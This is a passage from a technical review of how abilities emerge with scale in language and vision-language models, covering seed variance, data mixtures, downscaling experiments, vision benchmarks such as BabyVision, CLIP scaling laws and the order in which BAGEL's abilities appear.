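In most of the evidence above, each point on a chart comes from a single training run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. One task was addition with the digits in reverse order. They trained 200 copies at each model size on problems up to length 35 and tested them on problems of length 40.

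At many model sizes, the training runs split into two clusters, one that could handle the longer problems and one that couldn't. The most common score jumped sharply at a certain size. The share of runs that got more than 20% right rose more gradually, apart from a sudden change between two and three layers. A chart with one run per size can therefore show either a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on which cluster each run landed in.

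The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token in the answer. They also made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset the last attention layer and output layer in each, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU in the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times larger had no such failures under the same treatment. The training losses of the 80 small copies were distributed smoothly around a single peak. A scaling law that predicts loss would not capture the difference between copies that could do the task and copies that couldn't, because their losses were almost the same.

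It is unclear how far this result carries over to large models, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model 200 times. The failing MMLU copies also mainly lacked the multiple-choice format, which is a rather narrow ability. Still, the result suggests that forecasts should give the probability that a run of a given size learns an ability, such as 60% at 10 billion parameters, and how well the successful runs perform, rather than a single size at which the ability appears.

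*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* offers a reason for the split. Its language-model experiments used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and short tasks such as continuing a repeated pattern. The probability of the right token, another continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. At the same point, several attention heads (the parallel units that determine which earlier tokens the model uses) went from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the relevant tokens.

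The team then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the leap into the one before it, and most of the ability appeared in the earlier checkpoint, so the patterns are a cause of the ability. In a synthetic task where the researchers controlled which tokens mattered, longer inputs and patterns of medium sparsity made learning more abrupt or prevented it. An image adds hundreds of tokens to the input, and a question about one circled face depends on only a few of them, so models may also learn selective emphasis abruptly or not at all. These experiments don't test that because they used only text and synthetic sequences.

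The data mixture can also produce jumps. In a 2025 study described by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the model memorised essentially none of them, even after each fact had appeared thousands of times. Memorisation also changed sharply with model size. Both transitions were visible in the validation loss, so a thresholded score can't explain them. A scaling law fitted to one data mixture has no term for the share of each kind of data, which is a serious omission for VLMs because their developers choose how many sketches, charts or marked-up screenshots to include.

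The main recent evidence against sharp transitions comes from Sun and Wang (2025), who found none on any of twelve benchmarks after analysing 1,186 models on six of them and 4,569 on six harder ones. Performance changed continuously with model size, often in waves, and the gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. However, these are public models from many families, with different data and training. If each family jumps at a different size, pooling them will make the change look gradual. The study is good evidence that parameter count is a poor predictor of a specific jump, but weaker evidence that individual families don't jump.

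Berti and colleagues take their demand for an internal mechanism from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), which argues that both sides are wrong to judge emergence by the shape of a curve, whether steep or smooth. In the science of complex systems, emergence means that it becomes possible to describe a system more simply, using a few higher-level variables. The attention experiment on Pythia is a step towards finding internal mechanisms for a few small text skills, since the researchers could produce the ability by inserting the mechanism. But the experiment needed a checkpoint that already had the ability, so it can explain a jump but not predict one.

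## Does a larger language model make a model see better?

A VLM such as LLaVA is built on an already trained language model, so text results can predict its visual abilities only if those abilities improve as the language model grows. They do, up to a point. When researchers use a smaller language model and keep the rest of the design the same, the VLM gets worse at visual tasks, especially those that depend most on the picture. But a strong language model doesn't guarantee strong visual ability. In early 2026, most leading models scored below the average three-year-old on simple picture puzzles, and in one VLM family, increasing the number of parameters about 59-fold raised the score by less than eight points.

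### Shrinking only the language part

Mark Endo and Serena Yeung-Levy of Stanford ran the most controlled experiment, in *Downscaling Intelligence*. They built four VLMs, each on a different size of Qwen3, an open family of language models (8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters). All four had the same image encoder (SigLIP, a contrastive model similar to CLIP), the same two-layer connector and the same training data. After training the connector on captions, the team trained all the parameters on 574,000 single-image examples, and then on 309,000 multi-image examples mixed with 150,000 of the single-image ones. The training data covered every task in the evaluation, so a small model couldn't fail simply because the task was new to it.

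Most scores fell modestly when the language model shrank from 8B to 0.6B parameters, but a few fell a lot. Grounding, which means finding the object that a phrase describes, dropped by 48%. Perceptual similarity, which means judging which pictures look alike, dropped by 38%. Scores fell much less on ScienceQA, which tests school science, and on GQA, which asks general questions about photographs. One might have expected ScienceQA to drop more than the perceptual tests, since the small language model knows less science than the large one.

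To test whether this pattern was general, Endo and Yeung-Levy gave the 8B model each dataset's questions with and without the image. They used the difference in score to measure how much the dataset depends on the image. On most datasets, the larger this difference, the further the 0.6B model fell behind, and the relationship was roughly linear. ImageNet was the exception, because the smallest model did very well even though nobody can name the object in a photograph without seeing it. Endo and Yeung-Levy think this is because the task is simple and ImageNet examples make up a large share of the training data. If they are right, plenty of training on a visual skill can make up for a small language model, at least when the skill is easy.

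Answering a question about a picture takes perception (picking out the relevant details) and reasoning (working out the answer from them). The team separated the two with an existing two-stage method called Prism. First, a VLM describes everything in the image that is relevant to the question. Then a language-only model answers from that description, without access to the image. The team could therefore shrink the language model in either stage and leave the other at 8B.

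Shrinking the language model to 0.6B in the perception stage alone lowered average accuracy by 0.15 (15 percentage points) on the kinds of data the models had trained on, and by 0.07 on MMStar, a separate benchmark. These drops were about as large as those from shrinking the reasoning stage, including on questions chosen to test visual reasoning. Prism's designers had assumed that perception hardly depends on the size of the language model, and had paired a small model for perception with a very large one for reasoning.

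I would not read the 0.15 as a measure of perception alone, because the perception stage also has to write a description. A small model may detect something in the image and leave it out of the description. The paper's scores also change a lot with the format. On OCR-VQA, a set of questions about book covers, the 0.6B model answered 41.1% correctly by itself. When it only described the cover and a 4B language-only model answered, the score was 71.8%, so the small model had evidently read much of the text and failed at a later step. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, the same change lowered the score from 71.3% to 50.7%.

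Endo and Yeung-Levy treat the visual input as identical across the four models, but their training adjusted all the parameters, including the encoder's. Each model may therefore have ended up with a slightly different encoder, and an encoder trained with a small language model may have learned less.

Their explanation for the loss of perception is that ordinary training on visual questions requires many separate skills, one for reading a chart, another for comparing two photographs and so on, and that a small model has room for fewer of them. So they tried making the job more uniform. They trained the perception model to do just one thing, which was to write out the visual details relevant to a question. Compared with training on captions alone, this raised the 0.6B version from 77.6% to 82.8% on familiar data and from 40.4% to 44.0% on MMStar. Part of what looks like a limit of size is therefore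 a limit of training. (A VLM with 8 billion parameters wrote the training descriptions, so some of a larger model's skill reached the small one through the data.)

The experiment stops at 8 billion parameters, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger. It shows that a very small language model impairs visual perception, but it doesn't show that enlarging an already large language model improves it.

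### Captions in languages that had no caption data

Endo and Yeung-Levy trained their models on every task. In *Florenz*, Spravil, Houben and Behnke (2025) asked whether a larger model also does better on a visual task missing from its training data. The missing task was captioning images in French, Spanish, Russian or Chinese.

The models trained on 10 million images with 32 million captions, all in English or German, and on 105 million sentence pairs that translate English into German, French, Spanish, Russian or Chinese. CLIP matched each English sentence in these pairs to a suitable image. Spanish therefore appeared in the training data only as a translation of an English sentence. To caption a picture in Spanish, a model had to combine two skills it had learned separately, describing pictures and writing Spanish.

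The team trained models with 0.4, 1, 3.5 and 11.2 billion parameters for four different lengths of time each, which makes 16 runs. They kept the image encoder frozen. They then measured the loss on captions in Spanish and Chinese and fitted

$L = \alpha_0\,C^{\alpha_1}$

where *C* is training compute, using only the best run at each level of compute. The exponent $\alpha_1$ was −0.15, so doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 10%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.26 to −0.04, which allows anything from a 3% cut to a 16% cut. For captions in English and German the exponent was also −0.15, with a much narrower interval (−0.16 to −0.13). The formula has no floor, unlike the usual scaling law for text, so it can't hold at very large scales.

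A second formula separates the number of parameters *P* from the number of training steps *S*:

$L = \beta_0\,P^{\beta_1}\,S^{\beta_2}$

The last two columns of the table translate its exponents into the effect of a tenfold increase.

| Test | $\beta_1$ (parameters) | $\beta_2$ (steps) | Loss cut from 10 times the parameters | Loss cut from 10 times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions in Spanish and Chinese, with no caption training | −0.16 | −0.04 | 31% | 9% |
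| Captions in English and German | −0.13 | −0.15 | 26% | 29% |
| Translation into Spanish and Chinese | −0.15 | −0.19 | 29% | 35% |

More training examples help about as much as a larger model on tasks that the training data includes, but model size matters far more on tasks that it doesn't. This is some of the best evidence that scale produces new combinations of abilities in a VLM. Spravil and colleagues used it to make a testable forecast that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 10 million samples would reach a loss of 2.31 on the unseen captions, with a 95% prediction interval from 1.93 to 2.76.

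Even with lower loss, the models all kept writing captions in English or German unless the team started the caption for them with a few words in a new language, such as "La imagen muestra" ("the image shows"). With that help, the models scored 1.7, 5.6, 24.1 and 26.6, from smallest to largest, on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles captions written by people.

The jump from 5.6 to 24.1 coincides with a change in model design, so it may not be emergence even though it looks like it. The two smaller models adapt Florence-2, an English VLM, while the two larger ones generate text with the language model Gemma 2. Gemma 2 may have been trained on more Spanish and Chinese before the experiment began, and Spravil and colleagues say earlier exposure to a language probably affects their exponents. With 16 runs and a change of language model between the smaller and larger models,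 the claim that size matters more than examples is plausible but not secure.

The team then trained the models further on a smaller dataset with captions in all six languages. On a multilingual caption test, the average CIDEr score in the four less familiar languages rose from 40.0 for the 0.4B model to 46.3 for the 11.2B one, while the English score rose only from 76.9 to 79.3. So a model 28 times larger was better mostly at writing in those languages and hardly better at describing pictures in English. CIDEr compares captions with short human ones, so it may miss extra detail that the larger model noticed, but these scores give no sign that it sees better.

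### Text-only training and the structure of images

An earlier result from image generation made people optimistic about how much language models could contribute. In 2022, Google's image generator Imagen used T5, a language model trained only on text, to turn prompts into vectors. T5 stayed frozen, and a second network generated images from those vectors. Enlarging T5 improved the images' realism and their match to the prompts more than enlarging the second network did. On a set of difficult prompts, human raters also preferred images made with the largest T5 to images made with CLIP's text encoder, although CLIP had learned from images and T5 had not.

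Much of this gain probably came from better understanding of the prompt. To draw "a red cube on top of a blue sphere", a model must attach each colour to the right object, and T5 learned to do this from text. The image-generating network still learned what cubes and spheres look like from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Imagen is therefore good evidence that scaling the language model helps an image generator follow instructions, but it provides little evidence about image understanding.

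Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT made a broader claim in 2024. Their "platonic representation hypothesis" is that as networks grow and improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if one network trains on text and another on images. They argue that text and photographs both record the same world, so networks that get very good at predicting either one should learn similar associations between things.

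Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using pairs of images and captions. For each pair, they listed the images whose vectors were closest to its image in an image model and the captions whose vectors were closest to its caption in a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. Language models with lower loss overlapped more with image models. But the best overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counted as strong agreement.

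Tests in 2026 weakened the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that scores on common similarity measures rise with a network's width and depth even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence disappeared on measures that compare the whole layout of the vectors, though networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the neighbour test with millions of items instead of about a thousand, the overlap shrank considerably and reflected only coarse similarity of meaning. Newer language models also did not continue the upward trend.

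Even a rough shared map would explain why LLaVA could join an image encoder to a language model with a single matrix, because beach photographs would already sit in roughly the right place relative to captions about beaches. But it would not help a model count how often two lines cross, since that number is unrelated to what the picture is about.

### Simple tests that strong language models fail

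BlindTest, a benchmark from 2024, consists of such questions. According to *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), its pictures are plain two-dimensional graphics, so that a model can't guess from context. The tasks include counting the crossings between two lines, naming the letter inside a red circle, following a coloured path on a subway map, and judging whether two circles overlap. People find these tasks trivial, but the four leading VLMs in the original study averaged only about 58% accuracy.

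BlindTest's developers also trained simple classifiers on the output of image encoders and found that it contained enough information to answer the questions, so the failure was in how the language model used that information. *Downscaling Intelligence* cites several other studies that reach the same conclusion about larger models. This suggests that a better language model, or at least a better-trained one, would help, but the language models tested were already strong, so more text training was unlikely to fix the problem.

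Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote the 388 questions in *BabyVision* using textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, and discarded any picture that needed much reading or cultural knowledge. The 22 types of question include tracing a line through a tangle, finding the one shape that differs from the others, and counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%.

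Language ability alone does not easily explain the rest of the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest language models of its time, scored 14.2%, slightly below MiMo-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters (15.1%), and the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL (14.6%).

Chen and colleagues also compared sizes within the Qwen3-VL family. The 4B version scored 14.6%, the 8B version 13.1%, the 32B version 17.4% and the 235B version 22.2%. The largest version has 59 times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only 7.6 points higher. The test's 388 questions are too few to tell reliably whether the 4B version is better than the 8B, but enough to show that scores rise slowly with size. Longer reasoning before answering also added little, raising the 235B version's score from 19.5% to 22.2%.

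Their explanation is that VLMs turn shapes into words too early. A person looking for the matching puzzle piece compares outlines directly, but Gemini 3 Pro described each option in phrases such as "a narrow neck" and reasoned from those phrases, which were too vague to distinguish two similar pieces. When tracing tangled lines, models followed one line to a crossing and then continued along a different one.

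Chen and colleagues rewrote 280 of the questions so that image generators could answer by marking the picture instead of using words, for example by drawing a line through a maze. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and all three generators scored zero on mazes. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of models that answer in words, but they don't suggest that models see well and merely struggle to put what they see into words.

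VLMs also do better on familiar kinds of images. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested six VLMs on images altered by three kinds of two-dimensional transformation. The models did well on natural photographs but much worse on sketches, symbols and letters from unfamiliar scripts, and larger models failed in the same way. The geometry was no harder in the sketches, so the models seem to rely on recognising the object. Simplified pictures may cause the same problem because they leave out much of the detail that makes an object familiar.

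Two further tests found even wider gaps between people and models. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* (September 2025) reported that on ClockBench, people read analogue clocks correctly 89.1% of the time and the best of 11 models 13.3%. The typical error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 17 tasks such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions in a drawing. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the questions and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, compared with 96.1% for three human participants. Each task has only five questions, so the percentages are rough, but GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks.

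### How far the gap had closed by late 2026

The gap has closed for some kinds of perception but remains wide for others. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with other frontier models in September and found that all six did well on recognition, fine-grained matching, counting objects and reading text in images. Locating objects in a flat image was becoming a strength. The models were less consistent at reasoning about space and predicting exact three-dimensional geometry.

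The table gives the highest scores for three of the hardest tests, with the human average for comparison.

| Test | What it asks | High score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | Tracing, matching and counting in puzzles for children | 85.7% (Kimi K3, with Python) | 94.1% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Intuitive judgements about images and videos | 55.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 93.1% |
| ActiveVision | Counting and tracing that takes a systematic search | 10.6% (GPT-5.5, July 2026) | 96.1% |

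The largest change is on BabyVision. In January, the leading model was 44 points behind adults, and in results that NVIDIA published, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about 8 points behind. K3 was tested "with Python", so it could write and run code, which can enlarge part of a picture or count its coloured regions exactly. The score therefore shows that a model with tools can solve most of these puzzles, but not how well K3 sees without tools.

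K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which is about 12 times as many as the largest Qwen3-VL. Extending the trend within the Qwen3-VL family to that size gives a score of around 27%. K3 scored almost 60 points higher, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than parameter count. Despite its size, K3 ranked 53rd of 73 models on the computer-vision company Roboflow's tests of detection, reasoning and other visual tasks, according to Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3*. It scored 42.4% on the reasoning test, against 72.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

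Newer models had nearly solved that reasoning test by November. Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) gives 94.0% for Gemini 4 Neon at high effort and 92.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort. Scores are much lower on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test built by Scale Labs and the startup Elorian. Its questions are ones people answer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who holds the unspoken authority in a room. Gemini 4 Argon leads Scale Labs' rankings with 55.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.6%.

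A Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), describes an analysis of more than 8,500 wrong answers on that benchmark. In 94% of them the model had missed something visible, and only 5% came from faulty logic. Using more reasoning tokens didn't raise the scores and sometimes lowered them. Cropping the images to imitate a person focusing on one part barely helped. Some questions call for social judgement, so some of the visual misses may be failures to see that a glance or a posture mattered. The result still fits the pattern in BabyVision, where better reasoning can't recover a detail that the model never picked up.

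The ActiveVision scores are from July and predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. BabyVision scores rose a lot within a year, so the 10.6% figure may be out of date.

### What the language part supplies

Researchers can estimate how much the language part contributes by giving a model the contents of a picture as text. *Separating perception from reasoning in vision-language models* (2026) did this with 210 crystal structures, which the models had to classify by symmetry. Three frontier models misclassified between 53 and 65 of them from images. Supplying the exact three-dimensional geometry as text raised accuracy by 10.0 to 19.5 percentage points, but the models still misclassified between 17 and 44 structures. Perception was therefore a large part of the problem, and reasoning about symmetry was the rest. With text, each model corrected 44 to 54 of its errors but made 10 to 24 new ones.

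Mathematics shows a similar split. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes an experiment in which Xu and colleagues presented the same problems as text, as images and as both. The Qwen3 models they tested did best with text alone. A forecaster can use a language model's mathematics scores as a rough upper limit for a VLM built on it when the same problems appear as pictures, but how far the VLM falls short depends on how well it reads the diagrams.

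Knowledge and reasoning carry over most directly, because the language model has them before it sees any images. Once a VLM has recognised a heart valve in a scan, most of what it can say about heart valves comes from text. The ability to follow instructions also carries over, as Imagen showed. Some skill at using visual detail seems to carry over too, since Endo and Yeung-Levy's perception stage lost 15 points with a smaller language model. But that skill needs training with images to develop, and the evidence that it depends on size comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

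Even knowledge is partly visual, because the model has to connect a name it has read with something it sees. In February 2026, Moonshot AI researchers released WorldVQA, which asks models to name exactly what a picture shows, such as the breed of a dog. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 47.4%, according to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*. Models did fairly well on brands and sports, which are common on the web, and worse on nature and culture, where they often gave a generic word like "flower". A language model may have read a lot about a rare orchid, but that won't help if its VLM has seen too few pictures to recognise one.

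A model's visual ability depends on when developers add images to its training data, as well as how many they add. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes several schedules that Moonshot AI compared while developing an earlier model. With the total number of tokens fixed, making images 10% of the data from early in training gave better visual scores than making them 50% late in training. Text benchmarks would not reveal this difference between two models.

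A larger language model cannot tell two similar outlines apart if the image encoder maps them to nearly the same vectors. BlindTest's classifiers suggest that encoders often keep the information for simple shapes, so the encoder is not always the limit. Where it is, a developer has to change the encoder or give each image more tokens. A forecast from text is therefore most useful for questions that a good written description of the picture would answer. For tracing, fine comparison and exact geometry, the forecaster needs measurements from models trained on images. The statistical link between text and vision benchmarks, covered in a later section, can be strong on average and still hide the difference between these two kinds of task.

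## Which abilities appear suddenly when models train on images and text?

Fewer abilities appear suddenly than one might expect. Contrastive models such as CLIP improve smoothly with scale at classifying and retrieving images, so researchers can extrapolate to larger models. Reading text in images is an exception, because CLIP models go from near-random to good scores within a short stretch of training. In the unified model BAGEL, the ability to make image edits that require reasoning appears late in training, but its score rises gradually.

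### Scaling laws for contrastive models

The usual scaling law for text predicts loss. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, fitted a law directly to error rates on tasks, which is closer to what a forecaster wants. They trained CLIP models on public data from LAION, a non-profit organisation. They varied the size of the image encoder (five sizes), the number of image-caption pairs (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and the length of training (3, 13 or 34 billion samples, counting repeats). Then they took the best model at each level of compute and fitted

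$E = \beta\,C^{\alpha}$

where *E* is the error rate, *C* is the training compute and α is negative. They fitted the same formula to three CLIP models that OpenAI had released. The table translates the exponents into the effect of ten times more compute.

| Test | α, LAION data | Error cut from 10 times the compute | α, OpenAI data | Error cut from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | −0.11 | 22% | −0.16 | 31% |
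| Classifying five harder variants of ImageNet | −0.13 | 26% | −0.24 | 42% |
| Finding the picture for a caption (MS-COCO) | −0.08 | 17% | −0.05 | 11% |
| Finding the picture for a caption (Flickr30K) | −0.19 | 35% | −0.10 | 21% |

These curves give testable predictions. The best model in the study reached 78.0% on ImageNet. The law predicted 79.1% for the next larger encoder after 34 billion samples, and 81.9% for a still larger one after 68 billion.

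The two families used the same encoder designs and nearly the same training recipe. The main difference was batch size, which changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points in control experiments. Cherti and colleagues therefore suspect that the training data explains why models trained on OpenAI's private collection improved faster in classification, while those trained on LAION's improved faster in retrieval. OpenAI's curves rest on only three models, so their exponents are rough. A forecaster needs a separate exponent for each task and dataset, which a language-only scaling law does not provide.

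Scaling one thing at a time can also make a smooth trend look like a jump. When the team increased the dataset from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs but still trained on only 3 or 13 billion samples, the smaller encoders did not improve and sometimes got worse. At 34 billion samples, the larger dataset clearly helped. The shorter runs alone would have suggested that more data doesn't help.

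### How often a concept appears in the training data

An average over ImageNet hides large differences between concepts. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked for the source of these differences in the training data. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly objects such as "goldfish", with some scenes and actions. In five training datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, they counted the pairs where the caption mentioned each concept and an automatic tagger found it in the image. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

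Accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its count:

$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log f$

where *f* is the number of training pairs that contain the concept, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of something adds ten points, the next ten points take 100,000 pictures. The same pattern held for image retrieval and for the quality of generated images.

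Udandarao and colleagues tested the trend in two ways. They removed the 50 million pairs that most resembled the test images from a set of 200 million, in case models did well on frequent concepts only because they had seen near-copies of the test images. Accuracy fell sharply, but the straight-line trend remained, as it did for models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions. Neither control rules out that models do better on common concepts because those concepts are easier to recognize. Dogs, for example, are more common online than wormsnakes and also easier to tell from their relatives.

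Rare concepts are a large part of the problem, since more than two thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the training data. Concept counts also correlated closely across datasets (0.63 to 0.97), so a concept that is rare in one developer's web data is probably rare in another's. On a test set of 130,000 images collected for 290 of the rarest concepts, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, and the drop was smaller for larger models.

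Counting captions alone also gave the straight line, so a forecaster can learn something about a vision model from text. But that text has to be the captions, not the books and web pages that a language model reads. The curves also average many concepts of similar frequency, so they would still be smooth if each concept went from unrecognised to recognised at its own threshold.

### Reading text inside an image

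Language models receive words as tokens, but CLIP has to learn to read text in images from pixels. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured when this happens in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*. They built 3,000 sets, each with a caption, an ordinary picture of the scene and an image of the written-out caption in varying fonts, colours and positions. In the main test, the model has to match each image of a written-out caption to the right caption in the list. The score is Recall@1, the share of images for which the right caption comes first.

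The team trained CLIP models on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.4 billion image-caption pairs from the web. They ran the training for 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion samples and saved 32 checkpoints in each run. ImageNet accuracy rose from the start. Reading stayed near zero and then took off at about 200 million samples in all three runs. That is 78% of the way through the shortest run and 16% of the way through the longest, so the onset follows the number of samples and not the training schedule. (Checkpoints in the longest run are 40 million samples apart, so the onset there is only approximate.)

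Park and colleagues then tested 114 public CLIP models with varied designs and training sets. Reading again appeared abruptly, at about 40% ImageNet accuracy, whatever the type of model. This is better evidence than the three runs, which shared one dataset and one encoder design.

The jump may come from the scoring rather than the model, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued for many text abilities. Recall@1 gives credit only when the correct caption ranks first, so second place scores the same as last. If the correct caption outranks each of the 2,999 others independently and with the same probability, the score behaves as follows.

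| Chance of beating each rival | Right caption comes first |
|---|---|
| 99% | almost never |
| 99.9% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 74% |

A model could improve a great deal without its score rising until it ranks the right caption first. Part of the sharpness therefore probably comes from the metric, and the average rank of the right caption would be better to plot. But the metric cannot explain the whole result. ImageNet accuracy is also all-or-nothing, with 1,000 classes, and it rose gradually from the beginning. Park and colleagues also checked whether a model matches a caption more strongly to the written-out version than to the ordinary picture. That comparison has only two options, and the preference for written text also appeared at about 200 million samples. The late start therefore seems real, even if the steepness is partly an artefact of the metric.

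The models were also much better at reading words than at understanding them. The best scores for matching an image of a written-out caption to the caption's text were above 70%. Scores for matching the same image to the ordinary picture of the scene stayed below 10% for most of training and reached about 10% only after a billion samples. A larger encoder, ViT-L/16, raised this to about 20%. Park and colleagues think the models may recognise the shapes of particular words without understanding the sentence. They also think the contrastive loss favours general content first and letters later, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

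Could anyone have predicted the onset? ImageNet accuracy follows a law that one can extrapolate, so a forecaster who knew about the 40% threshold could estimate when a new CLIP model would start to read. The threshold itself had to come from watching models cross it. The models in Cherti and colleagues' ImageNet curves were already well above 40% accuracy, so their smooth law covers only a range in which models could probably read. The training data matters as well, because DataComp-1B contains many images with their own captions printed in them. Without such images, CLIP might never learn to read, however large it became. (Park and colleagues mention another ability that appears only in larger CLIP models, responding to a red circle, which a later section covers.)

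### The order of BAGEL's abilities

Deng and colleagues tracked several of BAGEL's abilities through a single training run of more than 5 trillion tokens. For each test, they reported how many tokens the model needed to reach 85% of its peak score.

| Ability | Test | Tokens to reach 85% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | Average of six VLM benchmarks | 0.18 trillion |
| Generating images from text | GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions | 0.68 trillion |
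| Ordinary editing | GEdit-Bench, edits that real users asked for | 2.64 trillion |
| Editing that needs reasoning | IntelligentBench, 350 requests | 3.61 trillion |

A request in the last group might ask the model to surround a statue with the national flower of the country that invented sushi. The model has to work out that this means cherry blossom before it can draw the flowers. BAGEL's score on such requests rose from 15 to 45 out of 100 in the later part of training. Before about 3.5 trillion tokens, the model mostly returned the input picture with small changes.

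BAGEL's loss curves did not show this order. Text loss can also be a poor predictor of benchmark scores. In smaller trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, different data mixtures changed text loss by up to 0.07 with negligible effect on the benchmarks.

The argument that emergence only reflects the choice of metric applies less to these scores than to Recall@1. GPT-4o graded each IntelligentBench answer 0, 1 or 2, so a partly correct edit can earn credit, and the score improved gradually. Deng and colleagues concede that the metrics could create a false impression of emergence but consider it unlikely, and the change in the pictures supports them. The 85% measure is a little odd, though, because it depends on where the score ends. If an ability is still improving, a longer run would raise the peak and move the milestone later. Multiple-choice tests also reach the milestone more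 easily, because guessing already earns part of the peak score.

A bigger problem is that the team switched partway through training to higher image resolution and more data that mixes text with several images or video frames. If the shares of mixed data (25% before the switch and 45% after) are measured in tokens, BAGEL had trained on about 0.6 trillion mixed-data tokens by 2.5 trillion total tokens, and about 1.1 trillion by 3.61 trillion. Mixed data nearly doubled while the total grew by less than half. Mixed data contains the examples closest to editing, so this increase could account for much of the late improvement.

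Deng and colleagues give two different points for the switch in resolution. Their training recipe ends the low-resolution stage at 2.5 trillion tokens, but they put the switch at 3 trillion when they discuss the results. Both editing milestones come after the switch if it happened at 2.5 trillion, but only the one for editing with reasoning does if it happened at 3 trillion.

*Cheers* (2026) gives a clearer case of data causing a jump. Its unified model improved only moderately on GenEval while training mostly on real photographs with captions, then surged when the developers switched to synthetic images with precise instructions. The researchers attribute the surge to the new data, though a plot of the score against training steps would look like emergence.

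BAGEL's language model and image encoder (SigLIP2) were both pretrained before the token counts in the table begin. Learning to understand images mostly meant connecting these two systems, so it is unsurprising that this ability appeared first. The order in which BAGEL's abilities appeared would be stronger evidence of a general pattern if Emu3, which trained from scratch, had shown the same order.

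Two other results from Deng and colleagues suggest that the hardest edits depend on abilities that BAGEL already had. When they removed the encoder that supplies the content of the input picture, ordinary editing hardly changed, but the score on IntelligentBench fell by 16%. When they let the finished model write out its reasoning before drawing, that score rose from 44.9 to 55.3. All the curves in the study come from BAGEL with this reasoning turned off, so the ability may have been available earlier than they suggest.

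### Why combined abilities come late

An image edit succeeds only if the model finds what the instruction mentions, works out what the result should look like, draws it, and leaves the rest of the picture alone.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this with small image generators that drew shapes varying in form (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). They trained a model on four of the eight possible combinations and then prompted it for the other four. Prompts were three-digit codes, so the model couldn't fail by misunderstanding a sentence.

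The model drew rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but nearly everything was red, the majority colour, until about the tenth. Around the 20th pass, it could draw blue shapes in new combinations that differed from a training example in one property. Small blue triangles, which differed from the closest training example in two properties, appeared suddenly at around the 40th pass.

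Okawa and colleagues scored a model by multiplying its probabilities of getting shape, colour and size right. This score jumped during training, while the average of the three probabilities rose smoothly. They call the average deceptive because someone who asks for a small blue triangle needs all three properties. Schaeffer and colleagues start from the same arithmetic but call such jumps a mirage. The two groups agree about what the model is doing throughout training but disagree about which score matters.

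A toy formula gives the general pattern. Suppose a combined ability has *n* parts, and that in each training step the model has a probability *p* of learning any part it still lacks. If it never forgets, the probability that it has all the parts after *t* steps is

$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^{t}\right)^{n}$

With *p* = 5%, this gives the following.

| Training steps | 1 part | 2 parts | 4 parts | 8 parts |
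|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 40 | 87% | 76% | 58% | 33% |
| 60 | 95% | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

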